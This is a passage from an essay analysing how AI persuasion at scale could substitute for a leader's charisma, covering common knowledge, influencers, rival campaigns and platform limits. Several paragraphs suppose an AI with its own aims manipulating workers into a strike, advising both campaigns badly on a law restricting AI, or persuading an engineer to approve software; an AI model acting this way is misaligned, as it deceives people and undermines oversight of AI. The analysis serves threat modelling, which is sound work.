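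Leaders also attract attention. People travel to hear a famous speaker, and journalists repeat the speech to millions more. In the formula, charisma raises the share of people reached, the share who engage, and the effect on each listener. AI could make fame more valuable. In a 2025 paper, Schroeder and colleagues warn that if AI-written posts fill social media, people and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts and existing fame, which would favour celebrities and political elites over ordinary users.

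A public speech can also create common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose an AI privately persuades 1,000 factory workers that they should strike. If each is willing to walk out only if most of the others do, and none knows that the AI has spoken to anyone else, they will all keep working. A leader who gathered the same workers and won a show of hands could start the strike that afternoon, because each worker would see how many others supported it.

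The AI could tell each worker that the other 999 had agreed, but each worker would have to believe it. It would do better to arrange a meeting, a group chat or a list of names that workers could check. Private chats can prepare people for collective action, but people usually won't act together without some public event. A swarm can imitate that event online, but its fake supporters can't join a picket line.

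Users of one chatbot can also find each other without a leader, as those who wanted GPT-4o back did. Losing a product they liked had already given them a shared cause.

An AI might get many of a leader's advantages by persuading someone who already has followers. Schroeder and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that only an estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. Messages could still reach many of those offline through journalists, teachers, religious leaders and radio. Winning over one popular broadcaster might achieve more than sending a million texts, and could also bring the authority and trust that Patel considers the main source of power. But it would require skill with that particular person.

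### Rivals, platforms and public adaptation

An AI may have to compete with others trying to persuade the same people. *AI and the Future of American Politics* cites a survey in which most members of the American Association of Political Consultants said their firms already used AI regularly. If two opposing campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on the same million people, but one gets replies from 1.7% and the other from 1.0%, the first gains a net shift of about 0.09 points, compared with 0.22 without an opponent. This assumes the opposing effects simply subtract.

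Competition may not protect people if all the campaigns use the same company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the company, which decides what positions its model will argue for. An AI with its own aims could have the same advantage if it worked for both sides. For example, it could argue equally well for each candidate while giving both campaigns bad advice about a law that would restrict AI.

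Honest swarms may not cancel out dishonest ones either. The 2025 swarm paper argues that social media often rewards outrage and fear, and that groups with ethical limits cannot copy a manipulator's use of fake identities. Platforms can verify accounts and look for suspicious coordination, but they also profit from the activity fake accounts create. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose in their first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant.

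People also adapt. Users of the quiet chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If persuasion drives users away, a company that persuades more forcefully may lose the reach that made the effort worthwhile. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research measures people's attitudes after requiring them to encounter AI persuasion, and doesn't measure whether they consider it legitimate. Voters who resent AI messages could ignore them, even if the messages work well on people who reply.

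### When scale can replace social skill

Talking to many people at once can partly replace charm when many small, separate decisions add up, as with votes, purchases and donations. It can also help an AI find the one person in a thousand who is willing to do what it asks. But if a particular engineer has to approve a piece of software, talking to a million other people may not help, and the AI needs to be good at persuading that engineer.

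Leading people takes more than many private conversations, because followers have to recruit, trust and coordinate with one another. Scale is therefore best seen as a separate source of influence that can make up for a lack of social skill in some tasks. This influence depends mostly on access to people, which an AI with ordinary social skill could have if it ran inside a popular product.
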